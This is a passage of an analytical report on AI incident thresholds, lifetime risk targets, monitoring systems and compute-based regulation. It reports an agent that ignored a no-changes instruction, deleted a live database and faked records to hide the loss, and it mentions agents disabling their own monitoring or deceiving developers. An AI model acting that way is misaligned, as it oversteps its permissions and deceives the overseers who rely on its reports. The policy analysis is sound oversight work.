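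Perrier illustrates the approach with simulations of a delivery business, which show how to calculate with an assumed tail but don't show what the tail of AI losses looks like. Experts have to estimate ε, the share of incidents that are extreme failures, and the incident threshold depends directly on their estimate. If ε is 1% and a tenth of extreme failures exceed the harm threshold, the escalation share is 0.1%. If ε is actually 2%, the escalation share doubles and the permitted number of incidents halves. Refitting may not reveal the mistake for a long time, because with ε at 1% there is a 37% chance that 100 incidents include no extreme failures.

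An analyst can also split the path to catastrophe into stages. If one in ten minor incidents becomes serious, one in ten serious incidents becomes a major accident and one in ten major accidents becomes a catastrophe, the share of minor incidents that become catastrophes is one in 1,000. A few hundred minor incidents are enough to estimate the first fraction, but estimating the last still requires data on major accidents, which are rare. Errors also multiply across the stages. If all three estimates are too low by a factor of two, the share is too low by a factor of eight.

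### What the loss record shows

The most detailed recent evidence on incidents and losses comes from the insurance industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares an index of incidents with an index of AI use. The incident index combines reports in a public database, lawsuits, and companies' own figures on banned accounts and harmful content. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending.

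By 2025, incidents per unit of use had fallen about 80% from their 2023 level, but the total number of incidents, which an incident threshold limits, had grown.

The fall remained in nearly every check where Trout and colleagues removed one or two of the data series. But the comparison uses only three yearly data points, and the incident index mixes real harms with misuse that companies blocked. The only comparison within a single company is much less encouraging. OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. That figure could understate the improvement, since a company that spends more on detection finds more violations.

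Trout and colleagues see signs that the largest losses are growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline later had to honour. In 2025 the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google, alleging that it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false claims in Google's AI search results. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits over AI systems, each of which could settle for millions.

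These cases show that AI can now be involved in more serious harm, but not that a larger fraction of incidents is severe. As in the earlier Pareto example, the worst loss is likely to grow as incidents become more numerous, even if that fraction stays the same. The rise in severity since 2022 looks much steeper than the growth in the number of incidents, but Trout and colleagues selected prominent cases and did not fit a distribution to a sample. Trout also works for a company that underwrites AI risk and would benefit from more demand for insurance.

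If both trends are real, they have opposite effects on the hazard. A fivefold fall in incidents per use would cancel out a fivefold rise in the share of incidents that escalate, leaving the catastrophe risk per use unchanged. But a regulator who saw only the incident count would conclude that the system had become five times safer.

Trout and colleagues also doubt that insurers can learn the loss distribution from past claims before the technology changes. They recommend using performance tests of current systems instead. For an incident threshold, that would mean testing each new model to see how far a small failure can spread, rather than reusing the old share.

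### When small and large harms have different causes

An incident threshold helps limit catastrophes only if small incidents and catastrophes share causes. Both can involve a language model without sharing a cause. For example, reducing how often chatbots invent refund policies would not make a terrorist less likely to carry out a pathogen attack with a language model's help.

An AI agent from the coding company Replit, under instructions to make no changes, deleted a live database and then faked about 4,000 records to hide the loss. An agent that ignores a restriction and conceals the result could do far more damage with wider access, so such incidents are much better evidence about loss of control than wrong answers are.

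Counting incidents that can escalate together with those that can't can hide a growing danger. Suppose a system gives 18 wrong answers a year, which never escalate, and has two cases of an agent exceeding its permissions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of escalating. The yearly hazard is 0.2%, and the regulator sets the threshold at 20 incidents a year. The next year, the developer halves the wrong answers to nine, but the agent cases double to four. The count drops to 13 even though the hazard has doubled to 0.4%.

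A better rule gives each kind of incident its own escalation share and adds up the results. Let n₁, n₂ and so on be the yearly rates of each kind and s₁, s₂ and so on their shares:

n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … + h₀ ≤ permitted hazard

The term h₀ is the hazard from catastrophes with no countable incident beforehand. A careful attacker might use a model for months without triggering any alarm, so h₀ could be most of the total hazard from deliberate misuse. If h₀ made up half of a permitted 0.2%, the threshold in the first example would fall from two incidents to one. If it made up the whole 0.2%, any incident would be too many, and even a year without incidents would not show that the system complied.

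### Telling a high rate from bad luck

A system that averages two incidents a year will sometimes have four or five by chance. If incidents occur independently, their number follows the Poisson distribution introduced earlier, so a regulator can calculate how often a threshold set at a given count would trigger a false alarm.

| Alarm sounds at | False alarm when the true rate is 2 | Alarm when the true rate is 4 | Alarm when the true rate is 8 |
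|---|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 32% | 76% | 99% |
| 4 incidents | 14% | 57% | 96% |
| 5 incidents | 5% | 37% | 90% |
| 6 incidents | 2% | 21% | 81% |

For a system exactly at the threshold of two incidents a year, an alarm set at five incidents would go off falsely in about 5% of years, which is the error rate many scientists accept. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 24%. If the true rate doubles to four, the alarm goes off in only 37% of years, so a system with twice the permitted hazard would usually go undetected that year.

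Increases are much easier to detect with larger counts. If the threshold were 20 incidents a year instead of two, an alarm set at 28 would have about the same 5% chance of being false and would catch a doubled rate 98% of the time. This is the main statistical argument for counting minor incidents, provided their escalation share is known well enough.

These figures assume that incidents are independent. Trout and colleagues note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect can cause failures at many customers at once. If incidents came in bursts of five but still averaged two a year, an alarm set at five incidents would go off falsely in 33% of years. A regulator could count each burst as a single incident, but then a defect that reached five hospitals would count the same as one that reached a single shop.

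A yearly count also delays the response, since a developer with five incidents by March shouldn't have to wait until December. Checking the last twelve months every week would be faster but would give chance many more opportunities to set off a false alarm. A sequential test allows continuous checking while limiting that risk. It compares how well the allowed rate of two a year and a doubled rate of four explain the record so far. After n incidents in t years, the ratio between the two explanations is:

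2^n × e^(−2t)

Each incident doubles the ratio, and each year without one divides it by about 7.4. If the true rate is two or less, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 (Ville's inequality), no matter how often anyone checks. The alarm would therefore sound after five incidents in the first 12 weeks, six in the first seven months or seven in the first eleven months.

The 5% now covers the system's whole life instead of one year, but the test is less sensitive. Detecting a doubled rate takes about four years on average, and detecting a rate of eight incidents a year takes about one. Four years is far too long for a system with a five-year life and a growing hazard. Two incidents a year provide little information, whichever test is used.

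### Monitoring against a risk budget

Some researchers would rather estimate risk continuously than wait for incidents. CENTRY, the monitoring system that Banerjee and Raju propose, observes a deployed AI system's inputs and actions and predicts its next action. It uses the difference between the predicted and actual actions to update estimates of the risk from the system's data, hardware and model. Each of these sources has its own risk budget, and the monitor can restrict a source whose estimated risk is too high.

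Banerjee and Raju prove that, under certain conditions, all three budgets will hold for a whole period with a stated probability. The method resembles dividing a lifetime target among years. For a total failure probability δ over T steps, the simplest rule allows each source δ / (3T) per step. With a δ of 1% and five yearly steps, that is 0.067% per source per year.

CENTRY measures risk as expected harm, so the theorem limits the chance that expected harm exceeds a budget, not the chance that a catastrophe occurs. This 1% is therefore not a lifetime risk target. The proof also assumes that the monitor's probability estimates are accurate to within a known error, which must be smaller than 0.067% in this example. By the rule of three, showing directly that overruns are that rare would take about 4,500 comparable periods without an overrun.

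Another theorem puts an upper bound on the average time CENTRY takes to detect a lasting rise in risk. However, it assumes that the monitor's model includes the correct new trend from the moment the change begins. A regulator would not know that trend in advance and would want the monitor to discover it. The theorem also covers only a single shift to a new level, while an AI system's risk may keep growing.

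The limit on false alarms depends on more ordinary statistical assumptions. If the alarm level is three standard deviations above normal, the theorem guarantees a false-alarm probability of at most 0.56% per check. Daily checks could still produce about two false alarms a year.

Banerjee and Raju give the example of an assistant that confidently tells a clinician, without citing a source, that two medicines need no special monitoring when taken together. CENTRY had assigned a 4% probability to such an unsupported answer, so it flags the exchange. It identifies a poor source of information as the likely cause, disables that source, and requires two approved sources to agree. Banerjee and Raju assumed every number in this example, and nobody has tested CENTRY experimentally on a large AI system.

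Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, address a narrower problem and did test their solution. Their controller monitors a deployed model for drift, which is a change in the data the model receives or in how those data relate to the right answers. It takes a random sample of recent cases, obtains the correct answers and calculates an upper limit on the model's current error rate. While that limit stays below a threshold, the model keeps running with corrections that need few resources. If the limit rises above the threshold, the model stops answering or passes cases to people, and the controller moves on to stronger measures, such as restoring an earlier version or retraining.

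They prove that, with a chosen probability, the upper limit stays at or above the true error rate throughout the run. The proof requires random sampling and a loss between zero and one for each case. In tests on two image collections and an artificial data stream, the controller had almost no safety violations and recovered quickly with moderate use of resources. It did better than systems that only raised alarms, adapted all the time or retrained on a schedule.

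The method suits errors that are common enough to appear in a sample. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 answers are wrong takes at least 3,000 correct answers, and the limit has to be somewhat looser to remain valid at every moment. With fewer labels, even a perfectly safe model would fail the check. The controller could therefore monitor the minor failures that an incident threshold counts, but it cannot sample a catastrophe that occurs once in trillions of uses.

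### Missing and reclassified incidents

A regulator can count only the incidents that somebody notices and reports. If a fraction r of incidents reaches the regulator, the threshold for reported incidents is:

reported-incident threshold = r × permitted hazard / escalation share

When only half of incidents are reported, a system with four a year appears to have two and to meet the yearly threshold. If all incidents are then reported, the count doubles with no change in risk, and the regulator may punish the developer for being more open.

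Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is growing as AI failures become routine and attract less press coverage. Companies also have a reputational reason not to report AI failures inside their own business. Automated monitoring doesn't catch every incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. It also points out that no widely adopted system collects near misses for AI, although other high-risk industries use them routinely.

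The law does not yet provide a common definition of the incidents to count. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident, which companies must report within two to 15 days, mainly by harm that has already happened, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act also cover some events before any harm occurs, including a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent disabled its own monitoring but hurt nobody, the event might therefore be reportable in California but not in the EU, even though it could be a better warning of catastrophe than many incidents that caused injury.

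Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved the more basic question of whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or several. Under a limit of two incidents a year, the answer can decide whether a developer complies. A developer that classifies its own incidents will be tempted to count repeated failures as one incident or to call a serious incident minor. If it relabels half of its serious incidents as minor, the count halves but the hazard stays the same, so the true escalation share per counted incident doubles.

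Audits can catch widespread reclassification but can miss a few cases. If an auditor checks 100 of 1,000 minor incidents and finds none that should count as serious, up to about 3% of the 1,000 could still be misclassified. That would be 30 serious incidents, when the threshold is two. Regulators could reduce the problem by defining incidents using facts that are hard to dispute, such as whether an agent acted outside its written permissions, instead of asking the developer how serious they were.

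Penalties make honest counting harder because a developer that would be shut down after a third report is better off not looking for a third incident. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure for severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for other incidents, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Anonymous reports could help a regulator estimate escalation shares and the extent of under-reporting, but the regulator could not use them to enforce a limit on a particular developer.

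### What a crossed threshold should trigger

Five incidents in a year are consistent with a true yearly rate between 1.6 and 11.7, at 95% confidence. The system's true rate may be slightly below its threshold or almost six times as high as the threshold. The first response should therefore be quick and easy to reverse, and stronger measures should follow if further evidence supports them.

A developer could use the alarm levels in the earlier table to do this. A third incident would be a false alarm 32% of the time, which is tolerable if it only leads the developer to investigate the causes and re-estimate the escalation share. A fifth could trigger automatic restrictions, such as removing an agent's access to payments or limiting the number of users. If the rate has doubled and incidents rise in proportion to use, halving use brings the hazard back to its permitted level while the developer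 looks for a lasting solution.

Interventions also have to succeed often enough to keep expected risk from rising. Banerjee and Raju derive the required success rate from how much a successful intervention reduces risk and the most that risk can grow when one fails. If success removes one unit of risk and failure can add three, interventions must succeed at least 75% of the time to guarantee that expected risk does not rise. A developer has to measure the success rate in trials on the actual system, so it should practise applying its restrictions before it needs them.

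Crossing the threshold should also affect later years. If one in 1,000 incidents escalates to catastrophe, five incidents carry a combined 0.5% chance of catastrophe, half of the 1% lifetime target. A regulator could deduct this from the remaining allowance and withdraw the system after its tenth incident, whenever that occurs. The lifetime risk would then be just under 1%, however fast incidents grew, as long as the one-in-1,000 estimate was right and every catastrophe began as a countable incident. Any unused allowance could carry over to later years, because incidents that never happen cannot escalate.

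Such a lifetime cap doesn't require inferring the underlying rate, but it is strict. A system whose rate stays at the planned two incidents a year still has a 54% chance of reaching its tenth incident within five years and being withdrawn. The cap also fails when the share grows as in the earlier table, because by the fifth year a single incident carries a 1.6% chance of catastrophe, more than the whole lifetime target.

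One incident sometimes justifies action because it reveals a cause that nobody had included in the escalation share. In 2026, according to Axios and the Associated Press, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after particular incidents involving its agents. It was responding to those incidents rather than to a counted rate that had crossed a threshold.

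## Thresholds that move with use, compute or capability

A limit of two serious incidents a year becomes harder to meet as more people use a system, even if each use becomes safer. Suppose an AI assistant handles 100 million tasks in its first year and causes two serious incidents. A few years later it handles a billion tasks in a year, each half as likely to cause an incident, so it causes ten incidents. That is five times the yearly limit, but only half of what a threshold of two incidents per 100 million tasks would allow.

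A trend-adjusted threshold is one that a regulator restates as use, compute or capability grows. Adjusting for growth can mean dividing incidents by use to learn whether each task has become safer, which corrects the measurement but leaves the acceptable amount of harm unchanged. It can also mean changing how much harm is acceptable as the system grows. A regulator can easily do the second while intending only the first. For example, replacing a limit of two incidents a year with two per 100 million tasks permits 20 incidents a year once an AI assistant handles a billion tasks a year.

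### Harm per use or harm per year

The main argument for a per-use threshold is that benefits grow with use. If each task is worth about the same to the person who requests it, the assistant now does ten times as much good for five times as much harm. A regulator who accepted the first year's balance has little reason to reject the new one. Unlike a total, a rate per use also shows whether the developer's safeguards have improved. The *Annual Safety Review 2014* from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives air-traffic incidents per million flight hours because comparing incidents with traffic reveals safety trends.

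An absolute limit on each developer can favour the more dangerous arrangement. Suppose ten small developers split the same billion tasks equally, and each caused two incidents in its 100 million tasks. Each would comply with a limit of two a year, but together they would cause 20 incidents. The single large developer causes ten and breaks the limit. A regulator could avoid this by setting one limit for the whole industry and dividing it among developers in proportion to use.

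However, a lifetime risk target limits total risk. If one serious incident in 1,000 escalates to catastrophe, an assistant that causes ten a year creates a 1% chance of catastrophe that year, which uses up a five-year target of 1%. A fixed limit per task, like a limit per flight-hour, would work only with a cap on use, because the total risk to bystanders can rise even as each task becomes safer.

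For catastrophes, the absolute threshold should determine whether the system may keep running unchanged, and the rate per use can help explain why the total changed. A per-use limit is reasonable for small harms that fall mainly on users, such as a wrong answer that wastes an afternoon, because the users also get the benefit.

Any rate per use also depends on what counts as a use. If an agent makes 50 calls to the model for a job that used to take five, and harm per job stays the same, harm per call falls by 90%. A developer could add its model to a search page, where millions of harmless queries would lower the rate. The most informative denominator counts only uses in which the harm could occur.

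### How fast a per-use threshold has to fall

A regulator can state a limit per use and still hold the yearly total constant, provided the limit tightens as fast as use grows. If use grows by a factor g each year:

per-use threshold in year t = first-year threshold / g^(t − 1)

With 1.8-fold yearly growth, the threshold must fall each year to 1/1.8, or 56%, of its previous value. After four years it is about 10% of its original value.

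| Year | Use | Per-use threshold | Yearly harm at the threshold | Yearly harm if harm per use falls 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 56% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 31% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 17% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 9.5% | 1.0 | 2.5 |

To meet this schedule, the developer has to cut harm per use by 44% every year. Even with a 30% cut each year, total harm would grow by 26% a year. If the running example's hazard started at 0.20% and grew at that rate, the lifetime risk would be 1.7% instead of 1%.

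The schedule has to be steeper if growing capability also makes each incident more dangerous. Suppose the escalation share doubles every year while use grows 1.8-fold. The permitted number of incidents per use must then fall each year to about 28% of the previous year's value, which leaves about 0.6% of the starting value after four years.

A schedule fixed in advance relies on a forecast of use. If the thresholds assume that use grows 1.8-fold each year and it grows 2.5-fold, a developer who exactly meets every per-use threshold causes 3.7 times as much harm in the fifth year as in the first. Recalculating each threshold from measured use removes this error but gives the developer less notice of what its safeguards must achieve. A regulator could publish a planned schedule and tighten it whenever use exceeds the forecast.

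### A safety limit set for future air traffic

European air-traffic regulators have set a per-use limit on accidents. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management (ATM) across Europe, issued the safety requirement *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001). It sets a maximum of 1.55 accidents with a direct ATM contribution per 100 million flight hours.

The reasoning appears in EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004), voluntary guidance for countries that want to set their own figure. A country divides its past yearly number of such accidents by its forecast flight hours for 2015. The past number is not adjusted for traffic growth because accidents must not increase, however much traffic grows. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which develops new air-traffic technology for Europe, likewise aims to cut the risk per flight hour so that the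 yearly number of fatal accidents with an air-traffic contribution does not rise, "irrespective of traffic growth".

A higher traffic forecast makes the limit stricter, so it is the more cautious choice. For countries without a forecast, the guidance offers yearly growth of 2.5%, 3.6% or 4.7% and suggests the highest unless the country can justify another choice. Over the 12 years from 2003 to 2015, growth of 4.7% a year would increase traffic by 74%, so the accident rate would have to fall by 42% to keep the number of accidents constant. With growth of 2.5% a year, it would have to fall by only 26%.

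Growth expectations changed even for air traffic, which grows far more steadily than AI use. *Multi-ANSP Safety Assessment*, a later risk scheme for several air-traffic service providers, allows for only 16% growth between 2007 and 2018, whereas the lowest of the earlier scenarios would have given 31% over 11 years.

The guidance also shows how a common limit can let some participants get worse. A country whose own calculation gives a stricter figure than the European one may adopt the looser European figure. Some countries believe they can't do this because they interpret the agreed strategy to mean that accidents must not increase in any country. An AI regulator would face the same choice with an unusually safe developer. If the regulator lets that developer's risk rise to the industry's limit, total risk also rises unless more dangerous developers reduce theirs by at least as much.

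In 2001, EUROCONTROL used accident records from 1988 to 1999 to set a limit for accidents. It didn't have enough data on less severe incidents, so it left those limits for later. AI has had many small incidents but no catastrophe on the scale that a lifetime target covers, so regulators have to start from a permitted hazard instead of a past accident rate.

Another difficulty is that older systems can use up all the risk a threshold allows. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a severe accident, so it expects one accident a century. If it builds 200 more, it can keep that expectation only by lowering the average chance to 1 in 30,000. If the old reactors can't be improved, the new ones would have to carry no risk of a severe accident. AI developers usually have less of this problem because they can update or withdraw their old models, except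 those whose weights they have published.

### Classifying changes in harm and exposure

Most AI harms have no official record of accidents or use, so analysts have to estimate both. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this with public data. The analyst first writes a precise question that states who is at risk, what exposes them, which events count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods, and uses the trends in harm and exposure to place the harm in one of four categories.

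| | Exposure grows | Exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rises | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falls | Mitigating | Receding |

Mengesha and colleagues recommend that the analyst leave the harm unclassified when the data are so poor that experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

Mengesha and colleagues' main case is Americans seeking support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They count a response as harmful if it encourages suicide or self-harm or fails to discourage it. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also published how often its models gave undesired responses in difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to other companies' chatbots as well.

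They estimate that such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with harmful responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share fell from 60% to 33%, so they classify the trend as Mitigating, although total harm grew by about two thirds.

Counting news reports would have given a very different result. A search of the AI Incident Database, which collects such reports, found two matching cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of this increase, which was at least 5,000-fold. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide.

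The estimated fall in harm per conversation depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own figures. Mengesha and colleagues assign a probability of 59% to Mitigating, 10% to Escalating and nearly a third to "unclassifiable". The rise in total harm is more certain, because their allowance for an error of up to a factor of two in each year's harm implies a chance of about 85% that the total rose. An absolute threshold would therefore have a firmer basis here than a per-use one.

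Yearly totals can also hide a reversal, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. In their estimates, the harmful share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying those shares to their user numbers gives about 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024, 640,000 in July 2025 and 130,000 again in December 2025, when there were seven times as many users as at the start. The yearly figures still showed a large increase. A regulator who checked every quarter would have seen the peak sooner and seen that the newer models helped.

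The trend category alone gives little information about a yearly threshold. If use rises tenfold and harm per use halves, total harm grows fivefold. If use rises by only 10% and harm per use halves, total harm falls by 45%. The trend is Mitigating in both cases. Mengesha and colleagues warn that readers should always look at the underlying estimates too.

The method works poorly for deliberate attacks, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks often go unreported. It could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. This is a serious gap for lifetime targets, since much of the catastrophic risk may come from deliberate misuse.

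### Alarms for an abnormal change in the rate

Some harms go on all the time at a low level. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of reporting rules on ten AI incidents and found that rules designed for single events handle such harms poorly. It cites OpenAI's disclosure that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for serious mental health problems. A rule triggered by the mere presence of harm would be triggered constantly, but if the rule requires more than that, regulators might never respond to a problem of this size.

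Gomez and colleagues propose an alarm for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. Financial firms already monitor fraud in this way, by comparing losses with a baseline and escalating when they exceed a set tolerance. For AI, Gomez and colleagues would take three steps:

1. Agree on common categories of harm, so that regulators can compare figures from different developers.
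2. Replace occasional research reports with continuous monitoring.
3. Set tolerances, such as a sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase over a set period, or a fixed level in one category of harm.

The order matters because a developer that starts with the third step effectively chooses its own baseline. OpenAI counts users with risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic counts conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could weaken a person's judgement. Anthropic found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A regulator cannot add these two measures together or use them to tell which company's users are worse off.

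An alarm of this kind can miss steady growth if its baseline rises with the harm. Suppose a regulator compares each quarter's harm with the previous quarter's and responds if it has risen by more than 20%. The hazard in the running example doubles every year, which is about 19% a quarter if the growth is smooth. The alarm would never sound, and the lifetime risk would still reach about six times the target. If the baseline were fixed at the first quarter, the alarm would sound within six months.

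The choice between totals and rates also matters here. If the number of ChatGPT users grew by half while the share with risk factors stayed constant, another 250,000 people a week would be affected, but an alarm based on the share would not go off. The third step allows for fixed levels, which would catch this growth if the regulator stated them as numbers of people.

Even a fixed baseline treats the harm that existed at the start as normal, so a regulator setting a lifetime target still has to ask whether that level was acceptable. Gomez and colleagues also point out that a reliable baseline needs far more data than the few recorded AI incidents provide. Developers hold most of the useful data, so a regulator would probably have to combine records from several of them.

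### Updating compute thresholds

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

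Fixed compute thresholds cover more models every year. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, notes that no model on the market had passed 10^26 operations when the US government first used the figure in 2023. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold of 10^23 operations would have covered only two models in 2017, but more than 200 by the time the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* was written.

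Maldonado argues that a rule meant for a handful of systems will soon burden many developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and proposes a definition that follows the frontier and is based on dangerous capabilities. A relative compute threshold would also keep the number of covered models small, but a dangerous model could then escape regulation without changing.

Suppose a law covers only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one. If the largest training run grows fivefold each year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, a model that was the largest at its release is no longer covered after about 17 months. It may have more users by then than ever before, and a five-year risk target would still have more than three and a half years left.

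As algorithms improve, a compute threshold has to fall to keep covering the same capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, developers can reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute after two and a half years.

| Purpose of a threshold that starts at 10^26 | Where it should be after two years |
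|---|---|
| Cover the same level of capability | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Keep the same position relative to the frontier | 2.5 × 10^27 |

The two results differ by a factor of about 160, so an instruction to "update the threshold" gives little guidance unless lawmakers also state the purpose of the update. The first result corrects the measurement, because a given amount of compute now indicates a different level of capability. The second changes what the law tolerates, because it exempts models more capable than those the law originally covered.

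Current laws leave much of this choice open. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament, and the law lists more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. The law also defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models. According to Maldonado, SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. A fixed interval has some value, because a study found that US federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had one.

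Some researchers would avoid repeatedly updating compute thresholds by using "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A threshold of 10^25 operations at 2023 efficiency would then also cover later models that achieve as much with fewer operations. However, researchers have not agreed how to calculate effective compute, and it would not account for better defences against misuse.

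Neither method solves the problem of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one at a fraction of the cost. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but lawmakers removed that provision in March 2026. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that these improvements can be equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much training compute, and suggests a lower threshold as a safety buffer.

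A regulator could reasonably raise a compute threshold after developers have shown that models of that size are safe, or once society has better protection against them. A long list of covered models may justify simpler paperwork, but it is a much weaker reason to raise the threshold, because if each model adds to the hazard, 200 models are more dangerous than 30.

### Marginal risk and moving baselines

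Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline, often the AI systems people can already use. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers choose very different baselines. Some compare a model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, and others with their own previous model or a competitor's.

There is a good case for considering marginal risk. If a competitor already offers a model that is just as useful to attackers, withholding a new one may protect nobody. A new model can also reduce total risk while exceeding an absolute threshold. For example, if a model with a yearly hazard of 0.3% would replace an older one with a hazard of 0.5%, a strict limit of 0.2% on new releases would block it and leave people with the more dangerous model.

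Small permitted increases compound when the baseline moves. Suppose each release may raise the hazard by 10% over the level already on the market, and the result becomes the baseline for the next release. If every release uses its full allowance, seven releases nearly double the hazard. The table shows this case, starting from the running example's first-year hazard of 0.20%.

| Releases per year | Yearly growth factor | Lifetime risk over five years |
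|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 2.1 | 7.5% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 99% |

Five developers that each released a new model every quarter would produce twenty releases a year. It is unlikely that all of them would use the full 10%, but every release in the table would comply with the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this danger a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. A ban on any increase would have the same weakness if tests could not detect increases smaller than 10%.

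Comparisons with competitors can also leave a real risk out of every company's estimate. Suppose two companies offer models that give attackers the same help. The yearly hazard is 1% if at least one of the models is available and zero if neither is. Each company can correctly claim that its own model's marginal risk is zero, because withdrawing that model alone would leave the hazard at 1%.

European transport regulators prevent this upward drift with the GAMAB principle (from the French for "globally at least as good"), which allows a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. If regulators can measure the risk accurately, the baseline can only stay the same or improve. Total harm may still grow as people travel more, so the principle alone would not keep an AI system within a lifetime target.

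An AI regulator could keep the useful part of marginal risk by fixing the baseline at a particular date and limiting the industry's total risk. For example, it might cap the combined hazard of all available models at 10% above the baseline. Replacing a model with a safer one would then free up some of that allowance, and releasing a model that added risk would use some of it. No developer could apply this rule alone, because it would need to know its competitors' risks. If the regulator could estimate every developer's risk, the lifetime risk in the running example would be at most about 1.1%, however many models developers released.

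## Assuming constant risk or modelling the growth

Most of the calculations so far need a growth factor for the hazard, and nobody has measured one for AI. A regulator could forecast the growth anyway, or treat the risk as constant for a few months, re-estimate it and repeat. Hydrologists have argued about a similar choice since 2008, and some have tested both approaches on real rivers.

### The dispute over floods

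Water engineers traditionally assumed that a river's flow varies within an unchanging range, so that old records are a fair guide to future floods. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues argued in *Stationarity is dead* (2008) that climate change had made this assumption untenable. The world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of it meant to last for decades. Many planners knew the climate was changing but kept their old methods because they found climate projections too vague to use. Milly and colleagues thought science no longer supported this objection.

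Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, accept that the environment is changing but object to how people estimate the change. A model with a trend has more parameters than one without, so its forecast from the same record is less certain and depends more on chance variation in the data. If the trend is real and the model describes it well, the forecast will be closer to the truth on average, and the engineer has to judge whether that improvement justifies the added uncertainty.

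Estimating growth from incident counts can make a forecast much less precise. Suppose an AI system averages 20 incidents a year with no trend. By chance alone, the ratio of one year's count to the previous year's will usually fall between 0.54 and 1.86. An analyst who mistook that ratio for a growth factor would forecast a five-year hazard anywhere from 2 to 25 times the first year's, when the correct figure is 5 times.

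Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, propose that an engineer should use a non-stationary model only if a known cause makes the change predictable. For example, records of how much of a river basin people have built over might justify a trend. Otherwise, the engineer should keep a stationary model and widen its range of outcomes. If ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 3 and an independent, unpredictable shift has one of 4, the engineer would plan for a combined standard deviation of 5.

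Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, reworked three published examples from American rivers and added margins of error. They point out that a trend model assumes the trend will keep the same form for the structure's whole life. When analysts choose that form only because it fits the record, they add another source of uncertainty, and the forecast may be no more accurate than one that assumes constant risk. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* (2014) adds that long records contain many local trends that later reverse.

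In their reply, *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) agreed that trend models are less precise and that flood records alone can rarely prove a trend. But they worried more about missing a real trend hidden in the noise. Physics gives good reasons to expect floods to change, and the effect will grow over the decades that a dam or dike is in use. They would therefore estimate trends from climate theory, models, data and expert opinion together. They also noted that their critics concede part of the argument by using a wider range of outcomes. If floods are less predictable in future than in the past, their distribution has changed, so the process is non-stationary by definition.

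Both sides accept modelling a trend that has a predictable cause, and both distrust a trend line fitted to a short record. They disagree about what to do when, as with AI regulation, there is good reason to expect risk to grow but no reliable forecast of how much.

### Tests of the two approaches

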